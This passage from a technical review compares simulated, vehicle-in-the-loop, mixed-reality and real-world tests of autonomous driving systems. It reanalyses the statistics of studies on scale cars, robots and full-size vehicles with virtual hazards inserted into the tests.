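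These percentages are very uncertain. Even if the eight unsafe runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure would run from about 25% to 91%, and they were repeats of only two tests. The second figure could still mean many missed failures, because simulated passes far outnumbered simulated failures. If 1 in 15 of the passes were unsafe in reality, the 1,294 tests would include about 85 real failures among the simulated passes and only about 16 among the simulated failures. The true number of missed failures is probably lower, because most of the safe runs repeated tests chosen for being close to failure, and all five runs of the comfortably safe tests were safe.

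The track runs also varied widely. In five runs of one test, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, whereas the simulator had predicted 4.8. Some of this variation arose because the testers had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues simulated several track runs five more times each, using the actual timings. The largest deviation between the real and simulated paths, on a measure that combines metres and seconds, was 5 to 11. Between repeated simulations it was 1 to 4, so random variation in the simulated runs does not explain the whole difference.

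The researchers replayed the data from the six unsafe track runs to find out what had gone wrong. In four, the planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and passing in front. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Apollo detected obstacles with lidar, so even this perception failure provides no evidence about simulated camera images.

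### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) repeated simulated tests on a physical LeoRover, a small wheeled robot. A neural network steers the robot along a track marked with coloured tape, using images from its camera. A search program added up to ten small circles of noise to the images, mostly in areas that strongly influenced the steering. The researchers selected 60 of these noise patterns, half of which had made the robot leave the track in simulation. They compared two simulated runs of each pattern with one physical run, for 120 comparisons in total.

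The table shows how often simulated results matched physical ones in the three studies that used a physical vehicle. The first figure for the scale car is an estimate from the published totals.

| Study | Vehicle | Simulated failures that recurred | Simulated passes that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Full-size car | 5 of 8 | 1 of 15 |
| Stocco and colleagues | 1:16 scale car | About 200 of 229 | 25 of 86 |
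| Sohail and colleagues | LeoRover | 58 of 61 | 28 of 59 |

On the two small vehicles, a simulated failure was a good sign of a physical one, but a simulated pass was much weaker evidence of a physical pass. The rates also depend on how hard the tests were. On the LeoRover, 43 of the 60 patterns caused a physical failure, so a tester who picked patterns at random would have found a failure 72% of the time. Picking patterns that failed in simulation raised this to 95%.

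Nearly half of the LeoRover's simulated passes were wrong, but the simulator may not have caused all of these errors. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter bends. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether their method worked on more than one layout. They attribute the robot's earlier failures on the physical track to the track's shape, but suggest that sensor noise, friction and lighting caused the failures that simulation missed. The tighter bends could explain many of those too. The two tests also used different definitions of leaving the track.

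Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their mapping study that results from small vehicles may not hold for full-size cars. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a larger comparison using NVIDIA's own road tests. They paired 138 real drives through intersections and 75 around curves with simulations rebuilt from the recordings, using the same driving software in both. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

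They used the pairs to correct the simulator's average:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

$F_i$ is the result of a real drive, $G_i$ is the result of its simulated copy, and $G'_j$ is the result of an extra, simulation-only drive. There are $n$ pairs and $k$ extra simulations. The weight $\beta$ is large when real and simulated results rise and fall together. It is close to zero when they are unrelated, so the formula then relies on the real drives alone. For the nearest vehicle at intersections, the 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations gave an average as precise as 807 real drives would have.

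Much of the high correlation may come from the traffic and not from how the system drove, because a crowded intersection brings other cars close in both the real drive and its copy. Rare collisions also have little effect on an average, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that average performance may not capture safety-critical cases. Testers cannot assume the same agreement for other machines, since the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was only 0.07 for a four-legged robot in the same study.

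### Images and vehicle change together

None of these comparisons can show how much of the difference came from the images and how much from the vehicle's motion, because both changed at once. Let $B(p,a)$ be the number of failures with images $p$ and vehicle $a$, each either simulated ($s$) or real ($r$). The total difference has two parts:

$$B(r,r)-B(s,s)=\big[B(r,r)-B(s,r)\big]+\big[B(s,r)-B(s,s)\big]$$

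The first bracket is the effect of replacing simulated images with real ones, and the second is the effect of replacing the simulated vehicle with a real one. The missing quantity is $B(s,r)$, the result of a ViL test. Without it, we can't explain the nine extra failures that corruptions caused on the Donkey Car. Real images may have added 30 failures while the real vehicle prevented 21, or the images may have made no difference.

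Recordings of the drives don't settle the question, because the two causes affect each other. If a tyre slips, the car ends up in a different place and its camera records a different view. The network may then steer badly because the image is unfamiliar, even though the slip started the problem. Similarly, the scale car may have recovered poorly because its network could not recognise the track from outside, or because its steering responded too slowly.

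Measuring the two gaps separately can show that each part of a simulator has improved, but not how many wrong test verdicts each part had caused. For example, *R-CARLA* (2025), which describes a simulator for autonomous racing, reports that a better vehicle model reduced the gap by 42% compared with the system the simulator builds on, while a digital copy of the track and better sensor simulation reduced it by 81%.

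The computer can also differ between the two tests. One participant in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study with several companies, said that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on a vehicle's limited hardware. Fremont and colleagues list different computers as a possible cause of the discrepancies they found. The scale-car trial by Lambertenghi and colleagues, which used one workstation throughout, includes the missing ViL test.

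## One scale car tested four ways

Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) ran the same driving systems on matching tracks in fully simulated, vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL), mixed-reality and real drives. The results show how often each kind of test leads to the same verdict as a real drive, and the ViL drives help separate the effect of the images from the effect of the vehicle.

### The car, the rooms and the driving systems

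The researchers used a Donkey Car, the type of small electric car used in the earlier study by Stocco and colleagues. It had a front camera and a depth sensor, which they call a lidar. The depth sensor returns an image of 256 by 192 distances.

The main test room was a robotics lab, 6 metres square, with few objects in the background. Its looped track was about 4 metres across, with seven bends, white lane edges 10 centimetres wide and a dotted centre line. The second room was larger and triangular, with a cluttered background. Its track had two half-circles joined by straights, lane edges only 3 centimetres wide and no centre line. The researchers rebuilt both tracks in the Donkey Car simulator and used photographs of the real floors as textures.

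Each of the three scenarios had two stationary obstacles. In the easier of the first two, the obstacles stood on straights shortly after bends, where the car had time to react. In the harder one, the first obstacle stood on a bend and the second immediately after it, in the car's expected path. The third scenario used the second room, with one obstacle in full view on a straight and another partly hidden on a curve.

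The end-to-end system was a version of DAVE-2 trained only on photographs, none of which showed the second room. The researchers recorded 50 laps in the lab with obstacles in varying places, including some recoveries from outside the track, and added mirror images to reach nearly 180,000 samples. The network learned to follow the track and move sideways around obstacles.

The modular system did not use the camera. It grouped nearby points from the depth sensor into obstacles, chose a path around them and followed it. On the real track, motion-capture cameras supplied the car's position. The system's results are therefore evidence about simulated depth data, but not about simulated camera images.

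In the mixed-reality drives, only the obstacles were virtual, so the floor, lane markings and room were real.

### Failures and paths

A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track. In the lab, the researchers repeated each real drive at least five times and continued until at least four runs had succeeded. They then ran the other kinds of test the same number of times. In the second room they ran each test three times and left out ViL, because they expected the room to affect mainly perception. The table shows the failed runs.

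| System and scenario | Real | SiL | ViL | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easier | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, harder | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3/3 | 0/3 | – | 3/3 |
| Modular, easier | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, harder | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, new room | 0/3 | 0/3 | – | 0/3 |

Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real drives in all six rows. SiL matched the real drives in three rows, but those rows had no failures in any kind of test, so they cannot show which kind is more realistic.

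Simulation results for the end-to-end network were misleading in both directions. In the harder scenario, they were a false alarm. The network left the track while avoiding an obstacle in every simulated run, after completing an average of 44% of the route in SiL and 43% in ViL. In the new room, they gave false confidence, because the network failed every real run.

In the harder scenario, the modular system collided twice and left the track twice in the real drives. It did the same in mixed reality, with the collisions at the same place and the departures at slightly different times and positions. The two ViL failures involved a different obstacle and a different stretch of track, so ViL probably wasn't just reproducing the real failures less often.

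The researchers also compared the paths with the Fréchet distance:

$$F(P,Q)=\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\max_{t}\;\lVert P(\alpha(t))-Q(\beta(t))\rVert$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two paths, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how far along each path a point has moved at time $t$. If two people each walk one path from start to finish without turning back, $F$ is the length of the shortest rope that could connect them the whole way. The table gives the average distance from the real paths in metres.

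| System and scenario | SiL | ViL | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easier | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| End-to-end, harder | 3.25 | 3.55 | 0.30 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3.73 | – | 0.40 |
| Modular, easier | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Modular, harder | 1.37 | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| Modular, new room | 0.37 | – | 0.15 |

Much of the 3.25-metre Fréchet distance in SiL probably comes from the same failure that the first table already counts, so the drop to 0.30 metres in MR may overstate the improvement in steering. The Fréchet distance depends partly on where the paths end, and a car that leaves a looped track less than halfway round finishes on the far side from a car that completes the lap.

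The rows in which every run succeeded are better evidence about steering. In those rows, the mixed-reality paths were 39 to 59% closer to the real paths than the SiL paths were. The comparison would be stronger if it included the distance between repeated real drives, because 0.27 metres might be within the car's normal variation from run to run.

### Images or vehicle

The ViL drives separate the effect of the images from that of the vehicle, which the earlier comparisons did not. In the harder scenario, the end-to-end network failed all five runs with rendered images and a simulated car. It still failed all five when a real car replaced the simulated one, but failed none when real images replaced the rendered ones. The images therefore account for the whole difference in these runs.

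The simulated car moved quite differently from the real one. Given the same steering commands, the real car had an average turning radius of 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. The simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller to the left and 0.16 metres smaller to the right. On a path with sharp turns, its route deviated from the real car's by 0.38 metres. With constant throttle, it travelled 30% further than the real car, yet its average speed was 70% lower. Those two figures are hard to reconcile unless the distance includes coasting after the throttle command ended.

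ViL removed almost all these differences. This is expected because it uses the same physical car, so the result mainly confirms that the tracking and control equipment worked. Braking was an exception. The real car needed 18 centimetres to stop, which SiL underestimated by 2 centimetres and ViL overestimated by 5. At its test speed, the car covers 5 centimetres in about 0.12 seconds, so a delay somewhere in the loop might explain ViL's error.

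In the lecture slides *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco (2026) names the perception gap as the main source of failure in the study, and the end-to-end results support this. Stocco also attributes SiL's misleading outcomes to oversimplified vehicle dynamics, but that explanation does not fit the harder scenario, where the network failed just as often with a real vehicle.

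To test the cause more directly, the researchers bypassed the modular system's perception software and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight SiL runs of the harder scenario, so the four earlier real failures came from perception. The gap between the SiL and real paths also fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25, although part of this improvement must come from the absence of failed runs.

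Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the perception errors did not appear in SiL because its depth data were too clean. But the mixed-reality obstacles also had clean, simulated depth values, and the system still failed four times. Noisy measurements of the obstacle cannot explain those failures. Noise elsewhere in the real depth image may have disrupted the grouping of points, or the real car's motion may have brought the obstacles into view later. Giving the planner perfect positions in the mixed-reality drives too would have shown whether perception also caused those failures.

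### What three, five or eight runs can establish

In the harder scenario, the end-to-end network failed five of its ten real and SiL runs, and all five failures were in the same kind of test. If the kind of test made no difference, all 252 ways to choose which five runs fail would be equally likely. Only two of them produce a split this uneven, so it would happen by chance 0.8% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and the table gives the results for the other comparisons.

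| Comparison | Failed runs | Probability of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder: real and SiL | 0/5 and 5/5 | 0.8% |
| End-to-end, harder: MR and ViL | 0/5 and 5/5 | 0.8% |
| End-to-end, new room: real and SiL | 3/3 and 0/3 | 10% |
| Modular, harder: real and SiL | 4/8 and 0/8 | 7.7% |
| Modular, harder: real and ViL | 4/8 and 2/8 | 61% |
| Modular, harder: real drives with and without perception | 4/8 and 0/8 | 7.7% |

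Only the end-to-end results in the harder scenario pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The new-room comparison could not have passed it, because even a perfect split between three runs of each kind has a 10% probability of occurring by chance. With four runs of each kind, that probability would have been 2.9%. It is therefore plausible that SiL gave false confidence in both systems, but these runs don't firmly establish it.

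Showing that two kinds of test agree takes even more runs. If four of eight runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 16–84%. The real runs continued until four had succeeded, but accounting for that barely changes the interval, to 18–84%. Even if mixed reality and reality each produce four failures in eight runs, their true failure rates could differ by about 40 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 10 points would take roughly 190 runs of each kind.

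A few runs without a failure are also weak evidence. Zero failures in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 52%, and three failures in three runs is compatible with a rate as low as 29%.

Even these calculations overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat every run as independent. All the runs used one trained network or one modular system on three fixed layouts. If the simulator produces almost the same images each time, five identical failures may be little more informative than one. The 0.8% figure is good evidence that this network drove differently on rendered images in this scenario, but it does not indicate how often rendered images would produce misleading test results for another network on another track.

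In their 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that future comparisons report how much outcomes vary between runs, along with the full counts of passes and failures in simulation and reality. They also suggest separating routine scenarios from those close to the boundary between passing and failing. A car that fails half its runs is close to that boundary, so a small change in the data or the car's motion could alter its failure rate considerably.

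### Most of a mixed-reality image is a photograph

Lambertenghi and colleagues also placed real and virtual obstacles at matching positions and measured how closely the rendered and mixed images resembled the real ones. Average structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, was 0.21 for fully rendered images and 0.93 for mixed ones. The mean squared error (MSE) fell from 106 to 9. The researchers present these results as evidence that mixed reality greatly reduces the perception gap.

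Most of this improvement follows from the way a mixed image is made. If the inserted object covers a fraction $f$ of the image, the average error is

$$E_{\text{image}} = f\,E_{\text{object}} + (1-f)\,E_{\text{background}}$$

In a fully rendered image, both the object and the background contain rendering errors. In a mixed image, the background comes from the camera, so its error is close to zero. Suppose the object covers 4% of the image and the renderer's errors are equally large everywhere. Replacing the rendered background with a photograph then cuts the average error by 96%, even if the object looks no more realistic.

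We can reverse this calculation to find what obstacle size would produce the published scores, assuming that the virtual obstacle in the mixed images was no more realistic than an average part of a fully rendered image and that the background was perfect. The MSE would fall from 106 to 9 if the obstacle covered about 8.6% of the image, and SSIM would rise from 0.21 to 0.93 if it covered about 8.9%. Both scores are therefore consistent with an obstacle that filled roughly a tenth of the image and looked no better than it did in SiL.

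This does not rule out that the obstacle looked better, because the paper does not give the obstacle's share of the image. Two photographs taken from the same spot also differ slightly because of noise and small camera movements, which would account for some of the remaining error. A tester could measure the obstacle's realism by calculating the error only inside its outline and comparing it with the error between two photographs of a real obstacle.

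The share of the image that an obstacle fills also depends on its distance. At 160 centimetres, it covers a sixteenth of the area it covers at 40 centimetres, so the score for the whole image can improve as the obstacle gets farther away, even if the obstacle itself is reproduced less accurately.

To measure how closely the real and virtual obstacles aligned, the researchers drew boxes around them by hand and calculated the boxes' overlap (IoU). The table also gives the distance between the two in the depth data.

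| Distance from car | IoU, one obstacle | IoU, two obstacles | Depth-data error, one obstacle | Depth-data error, two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.81 | 0.75 | 3 cm | 8 cm |
| 80 cm | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3 cm | 5 cm |
| 120 cm | 0.90 | 0.42 | 6 cm | 4 cm |
| 160 cm | 0.68 | 0.29 | 12 cm | 14 cm |

For two boxes of the same size that differ only in sideways position, an IoU of 0.90 means one is displaced by 5% of its width, and an IoU of 0.29 means it is displaced by 55%. The alignment was therefore good for a single obstacle in the middle of the image and poor for two distant obstacles placed to either side. On a full-size car, an error of half an object's width could make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane.

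According to Stocco, even the two best measures for comparing single images correlated at most 0.30 with the networks' behaviour in the earlier experiment on image translation. The scale-car study contains another example of this weak link, in which the rendered images scored poorly on similarity but the end-to-end network drove all five SiL runs of the easier scenario without a failure.

### What the real background contributed

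Those five successful runs also help explain why mixed reality worked in the harder scenario. The network avoided fully rendered obstacles in the easier scenario, so it could recognise at least some of them. In the harder scenario, it failed on rendered images but succeeded when the same kind of rendered obstacle appeared in a real room with real lane markings. The main change was the background, so the driving result is mostly evidence that a real background helps.

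Drives with a photographed obstacle pasted into a virtual room would test this explanation. The existing drives used a real obstacle in a real room, a virtual obstacle in a real room, and a virtual obstacle in a virtual room. If the network also failed with the photographed obstacle, the rendered background would be the likely cause. If it succeeded, the obstacle's appearance would matter more than the existing results suggest.

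A real background helps an end-to-end network, because its steering can depend on anything in the image. The mixed-reality runs also show that this network reacted to the virtual obstacles, since it would otherwise have hit them. But the obstacles were stationary objects on an indoor track, and the network may have reacted to almost any unfamiliar shape in its path. A test of emergency braking for a pedestrian at dusk depends much more on how early the software recognises the shape as a person.

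The study does not test a modular system with a camera, so it cannot show how virtual objects affect a camera-based object detector. For such a system, how the inserted object looks may matter more than the background, and an SSIM of 0.93 for the whole image would be of little help.

### The unexplained success in the new room

In the new room, the end-to-end network failed every real run, completing 37% of the route on average, but completed every SiL run. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator's static visuals probably hid the change that caused the real failures. This is reasonable, since they describe copying the floor and lane markings into the simulator but not the clutter around the track, so the simulation may never have included the difficult background.

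But they did not test this explanation, and the floor, lane markings and track layout had changed too. Hanging plain curtains around the real track would have shown whether the clutter caused the failures. Adding photographs of the room to the simulated background would have tested whether the same clutter caused failures in simulation.

Leaving out ViL also removed the comparison that could have shown whether the network succeeded in SiL because of the images or the vehicle. If the network had driven the real car successfully on rendered images, the images would probably have explained its success in SiL. If it had failed, that would have suggested that the simulated car's tighter turns might have helped it round the curves in SiL. The modular system completed the real track, so the car could physically drive it, but the end-to-end network may have needed different steering commands to do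 so.

Mixed reality did reproduce the three failures, and its paths ended at about the same point on the route. This is expected if the real background caused the failures, because the mixed images contained that background. The result therefore supports using mixed reality to test a car in the place where it will drive, but it gives no reason to expect that mixed-reality tests in the lab would have predicted the failures in the second room.

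### A small car and a basic renderer

Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap, especially for the camera-based network. With a better renderer, the network might have passed the harder scenario in SiL and ViL, and mixed reality's advantage would then have been much smaller. The researchers expect similar problems, though of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, but the study contains no evidence of this.

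They also address the objection that a badly trained network might have caused the differences. The network completed all ten real runs in the lab, which answers the objection well for the harder scenario. For the new room, they argue that a fundamentally incapable network could not have completed the SiL runs. That argument is weaker, because a network that can drive a simulated car on plain rendered images may still be unable to drive the real car in a cluttered room.

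They defend using a small car on the grounds that they wanted to compare the kinds of test, not to measure how well a car performs. They chose the Donkey Car because it has an integrated simulator and other researchers had already used it. They accept that it may not reproduce effects such as a full-size vehicle's suspension movement and weight distribution, and that their findings may not hold on other platforms.

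The ranking could change with the vehicle's speed. The scale car moved at well under 1 metre per second, so it would travel only a few centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second. On a fast full-size car, mixed reality could reproduce the camera's view better than SiL does and still give less accurate braking results because of the delay.

In their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues caution more generally that an improvement over a poor baseline does not show that the remaining difference is acceptable. A test that is much more realistic than basic SiL may still be too inaccurate for deciding whether a car is safe. The four-way study shows that mixed reality did better than this particular simulator, but it does not set a standard for how small the remaining difference must be.

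### Miniature platforms with rendered sensors

Lambertenghi and colleagues presented the four-way study at a conference on automated software engineering in November 2025. Two other small-vehicle platforms from around that time are also called "mixed reality", but they are used to test something different.

*MMRHP*, published in October 2025, uses a 1:28 scale car in a model town 4.2 metres square. The car's motion is real and an external system tracks it, but CARLA renders all the sensor data that Autoware receives. This makes the setup ViL by the definitions used here.

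The developers measured the platform's position error, delays and vehicle response. They found that the car's speed changed by 2.11 times the commanded amount, a calibration fault that a tester could have mistaken for a fault in the driving software. They did not compare the rendered camera images with real ones, and they name the miniature vehicle's simplified motion as the platform's main limitation.

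Autoware's performance dropped sharply at 40 milliseconds of added delay, with its typical path error rising from 0.51 to 19.35 metres, a distance that must refer to the full-size virtual town. The paper gives the breaking point as a total delay of about 49 milliseconds, but this counts only the command link. Adding the paper's average delays for tracking, simulation and Autoware's processing brings the total to about 100 milliseconds. Anyone using the result to set a delay limit for another platform would need the larger figure.

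The robots in the testbed that Ahmad and colleagues described in June 2026 also drove using simulated camera and lidar data from CARLA, although they carry real cameras and lidars. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robots, and real inertial sensors measured their movement.

The team tested a controller that coordinates groups of 5, 10 or 12 vehicles, more than half of them physical. With the controller, every vehicle reached its destination without a collision, compared with 50 to 77% for the alternatives. Success also remained high across different kinds of weather simulated in CARLA. These results are evidence that the controller can work with real robots, but they don't show whether a camera would see as well in real rain as in simulated rain.

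The table compares what was real on each platform and what the researchers checked.

| Platform | Camera and depth or lidar data | Vehicle motion | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale car in MR, Lambertenghi and colleagues | Real, with virtual obstacles | Real | Similarity to real images and depth data; failures and paths in matching real drives |
| *MMRHP* | Rendered in CARLA | Real | Position error, delay and vehicle response |
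| Robot testbed, Ahmad and colleagues | Rendered in CARLA | Real for the physical robots | Training results and success of a group controller |

Only the first platform puts real camera images into the test, so only its results bear on whether blending narrows the perception gap. The other two could help answer the question if their developers repeated some drives with the vehicles' own cameras. The robots in the 2026 testbed already have the equipment for this.

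## Inserted hazards on full-size vehicles

In the scale-car trial, the car slowly approached stationary obstacles. On a full-size car, testers most want to insert people who step into the road without warning, because using real people would be dangerous. Shen and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Sim-on-Wheels, and Lambertenghi and colleagues later used its rendering approach on the scale car.

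### Virtual jaywalkers and a small electric car

Shen and colleagues used a Polaris GEM e2, a street-legal two-seater with a top speed of 40 km/h, on a closed track with a safety driver behind the wheel. They based four kinds of hazard on a US government report about events that lead to crashes: a static obstacle, a vehicle running a traffic light, a jaywalker in plain view and a jaywalker hidden at first. They created 40 variants in total by changing the objects, walking speeds, number of people and distance at which the hazard appeared.

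The tests used two driving systems. The modular one detects obstacles with ready-made networks, tracks them and predicts their positions over the next ten seconds. It commands a speed of 2 metres per second, or zero if it predicts a collision. The end-to-end network learned from about 400 recorded sequences in which a human driver braked for static objects or jaywalkers. It controls only the brake, while a separate controller steers along a planned path.

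A run counted as a collision if the box around the car overlapped the box around a virtual object. The table gives the collision rates and the average time the car took to reach its goal.

| Hazard | Modular: collisions | Modular: time | End-to-end: collisions | End-to-end: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacle | 0% | 53 s | 33% | 28 s |
| Vehicle running a traffic light | 0% | 86 s | 33% | 23 s |
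| Jaywalker in view | 12.5% | 34 s | 87.5% | 20 s |
| Jaywalker hidden at first | 96% | 38 s | 58% | 29 s |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the modular system is better overall than the end-to-end network at avoiding collisions. But the modular system hit the hidden jaywalker far more often, in nearly every run.

Its perfect record at the traffic light is also weak evidence that it detected crossing traffic, because a car that hardly moves will rarely hit anything. The researchers recorded 100 seconds whenever the car failed to reach its goal, so an average of 86 seconds means that the car either crawled or often never arrived. They found that the modular system kept braking for obstacles that did not exist. Driving the same route with the insertion software on but no virtual objects, and then with the software off, would have shown whether insertion caused any of these false detections.

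A human driver also attempted the hidden-jaywalker tests, watching the blended video on a screen in the car. The driver collided once, a rate of 8%, which implies about 12 runs. A person could therefore usually see the danger in the blended images early enough to stop. Shen and colleagues attribute the modular system's failures to the short time available and to the texture of the walls hiding the jaywalker, which made its perception software miss detections. If those walls were virtual too, rendering faults may have caused some of the misses, and a real wall might have caused fewer.

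The end-to-end network tended to brake late for jaywalkers, which it had seldom done when the researchers checked it on recorded data. They suggest that the delays on the car differed from those in training. Inserting the hazards added to the delays on the car, so the test equipment may have caused some of the collisions.

### Replacing a real obstacle with its copy

To test how closely a virtual hazard matches a real one, Shen and colleagues placed a real obstacle on the track and then replaced it with a digital copy in the same position. The car started from the same place and followed the same planned path each time.

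| What they compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Structural similarity (SSIM) | 0.833 |
| Camera images | Pixels that differed by more than a tenth of the brightness range | 4.9% |
| Output of the obstacle detector | Overlap of the marked regions (mean IoU) | 0.839 |
| Driving command | Difference in predicted braking | 0.18 ± 0.08 |
| Movement of the car | Distance between stopping points | 1.09 ± 0.49 m |

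The researchers conclude that the reality gap is small. Their image similarity scores are hard to interpret because two errors affect them in opposite directions. The photographed background raises the scores, as it did on the scale car. But the researchers took the paired images at different times on a windy day, so moving clouds and changing sunlight lowered the scores for reasons unrelated to insertion.

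The overlap of 0.839 may also overstate the result for the virtual obstacle. A mean IoU usually averages the scores for the object and the background, and the background score is close to 1 when the object is small. If the background scored 0.99 here, the obstacle scored only about 0.69.

If the brake command runs from 0 to 1, as is common, an average difference of 0.18 is almost a fifth of the full range. A network could produce this average by braking slightly more gently throughout, or by braking just as hard but later, which would be much more dangerous.

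The stopping points are the most useful result, because they include the effects of the images, the software and the delay. The average difference of 1.09 metres matters more here than it would on a main road, because the modular planner never commanded more than 2 metres per second. At that speed, the car takes more than half a second to travel 1.09 metres. If it brakes at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, its braking distance is 1 metre. The insertion delay of 98 milliseconds explains about 20 centimetres of the difference.

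The effect of this error at 50 km/h would depend on its cause. Suppose a car braking at 7 metres per second squared would normally stop just short of a pedestrian. If the virtual object appears 1.09 metres too far away, the car hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. If the system responds 0.55 seconds late, the car travels an extra 7.6 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h. Repeating the test at several speeds would show whether the error is a fixed distance or a fixed time.

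Some of the difference may be the car's normal variation. Shen and colleagues mention changes in background light as a possible cause, and the modular system's needless braking could be another. Comparing where the car stops in repeated runs with the same real obstacle would provide a baseline. Knowing whether the car stopped closer to the real obstacle or the virtual one would also show whether mixed reality makes the system look safer or less safe than it is.

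The modular system stopped without a collision in both versions, so the test verdicts agreed. However, it also hit no static obstacles in the main tests, and agreement on tests that a system passes easily is weak evidence. The end-to-end network failed a third of its static-obstacle tests, so it would have been a better choice for checking whether real and virtual objects cause the same failures.

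The driving comparison did not include moving pedestrians. Shen and colleagues photographed people and their digital copies in the same pose, but still figures can't be used to test animation, motion blur or the software's estimate of walking speed. They say many of the jaywalking tests are too dangerous to run in reality. A dummy on a motorised platform, like the one Fremont and colleagues used, would remove most of the danger.

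They could also have used their own training data, which included about 200 recorded sequences with jaywalkers. They could have inserted a virtual person into footage of the empty road, on the same path as a recorded jaywalker, and compared the network's braking commands in the two cases. This would have shown whether the network responds to virtual and real pedestrians in the same way, though it would not have replaced a drive on the track.

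### A virtual pedestrian and a real dummy

A French research project came closer to the missing comparison, though with lidar instead of a camera. *Carrying out the second evaluation test campaign in a controlled environment*, by Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues, describes tests of the automated Renault Zoé in February 2024. In one scenario, a virtual pedestrian stepped out from behind a virtual bus. In other runs, the researchers kept the virtual bus but replaced the pedestrian with a real dummy, which a belt pulled across the road at 6.5 km/h.

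This is a good design because the car, the road and the bus stayed the same. The table shows the number of failed runs, based on the researchers' notes on each drive, and omits five runs with no recorded outcome. For the dummy, a failure means the safety driver had to brake.

| Hazard | 15 February | 16 February |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual car approaching from behind | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Virtual oncoming car overtaking another | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
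| Virtual car from the right | – | 0 of 20 |
| Virtual pedestrian in view | 2 of 9 | 0 of 7 |
| Virtual pedestrian behind a virtual bus | 1 of 10 | 3 of 11 |
| Real dummy behind a virtual bus | 10 of 21 | – |

The car failed 48% of the runs with the dummy and 19% of those with the hidden virtual pedestrian. Piperno and colleagues call the dummy result worse "by a small margin", partly because their text gives a collision rate of 25% for both virtual-pedestrian scenarios. They consider the car's behaviour similar in all three scenarios. If the true failure rates for the dummy and the hidden virtual pedestrian were the same, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The runs are poor evidence that the two were equivalent, though they don't prove that the hidden virtual pedestrian was easier to avoid.

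The safety driver may account for part of the difference. Nobody has to protect a virtual pedestrian, so the researchers could let those runs continue until the car stopped or drove through it. With a real dummy, a careful driver may brake even when the car would have stopped by itself. Only two of the ten interventions have a note that the car had started braking too late, although the report's text includes three such runs.

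The timing may also have differed. Laser sensors on the track released the dummy, which was in front of the car within two seconds, while the simulator controlled the virtual pedestrian. With so little time, a small difference in when the dummy or pedestrian started moving could matter more than any difference in the lidar data.

The results for the car approaching from behind are more concerning. On the first day, the Zoé was hit in all ten runs without trying to swerve. On the second, it steered left and avoided the collision in all ten. Piperno and colleagues used the same settings on both days, and a split this complete would occur by chance only about once in 92,000 times, so something else must have changed. They stress that how accurately hazards are inserted depends on how well the car measures its own position, so a change in that measurement is one possible cause. A team that tested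 on only one of the two days would have reported a failure rate of either 100% or zero.

Testers watched a display in the car to judge whether a virtual collision had happened, and the display could lag behind events. They could have calculated collisions from the recorded positions instead, though errors in the car's recorded position would still have affected the result.

The researchers also compared the Zoé's map of occupied space with a reference map. For the car approaching from behind, the Zoé's map tended to be more accurate in runs that ended in a collision. As with whole-image scores, a pedestrian has little effect on the result because a pedestrian fills only a few cells of the map.

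None of this tests camera realism, because the driving software did not use the blended camera images. The system merges virtual objects into camera video only so that testers can watch the scene. After the first campaign, Régnier and colleagues suggested that a photorealistic simulator and a better blending method could make this video usable as input for camera-based perception.

### Waabi's trucks

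Companies have also adopted live insertion but have published far less about the results. Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, calls its method Mixed Reality Testing. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025), written by Waabi's founder and chief executive, describes a truck that drives on a closed track while software alters the data from its physical sensors, including the lidar and cameras. The truck's full driving software then receives the altered data. The inserted hazards can include jaywalking crowds, children running out from behind parked cars and a drunk driver heading straight for the truck.

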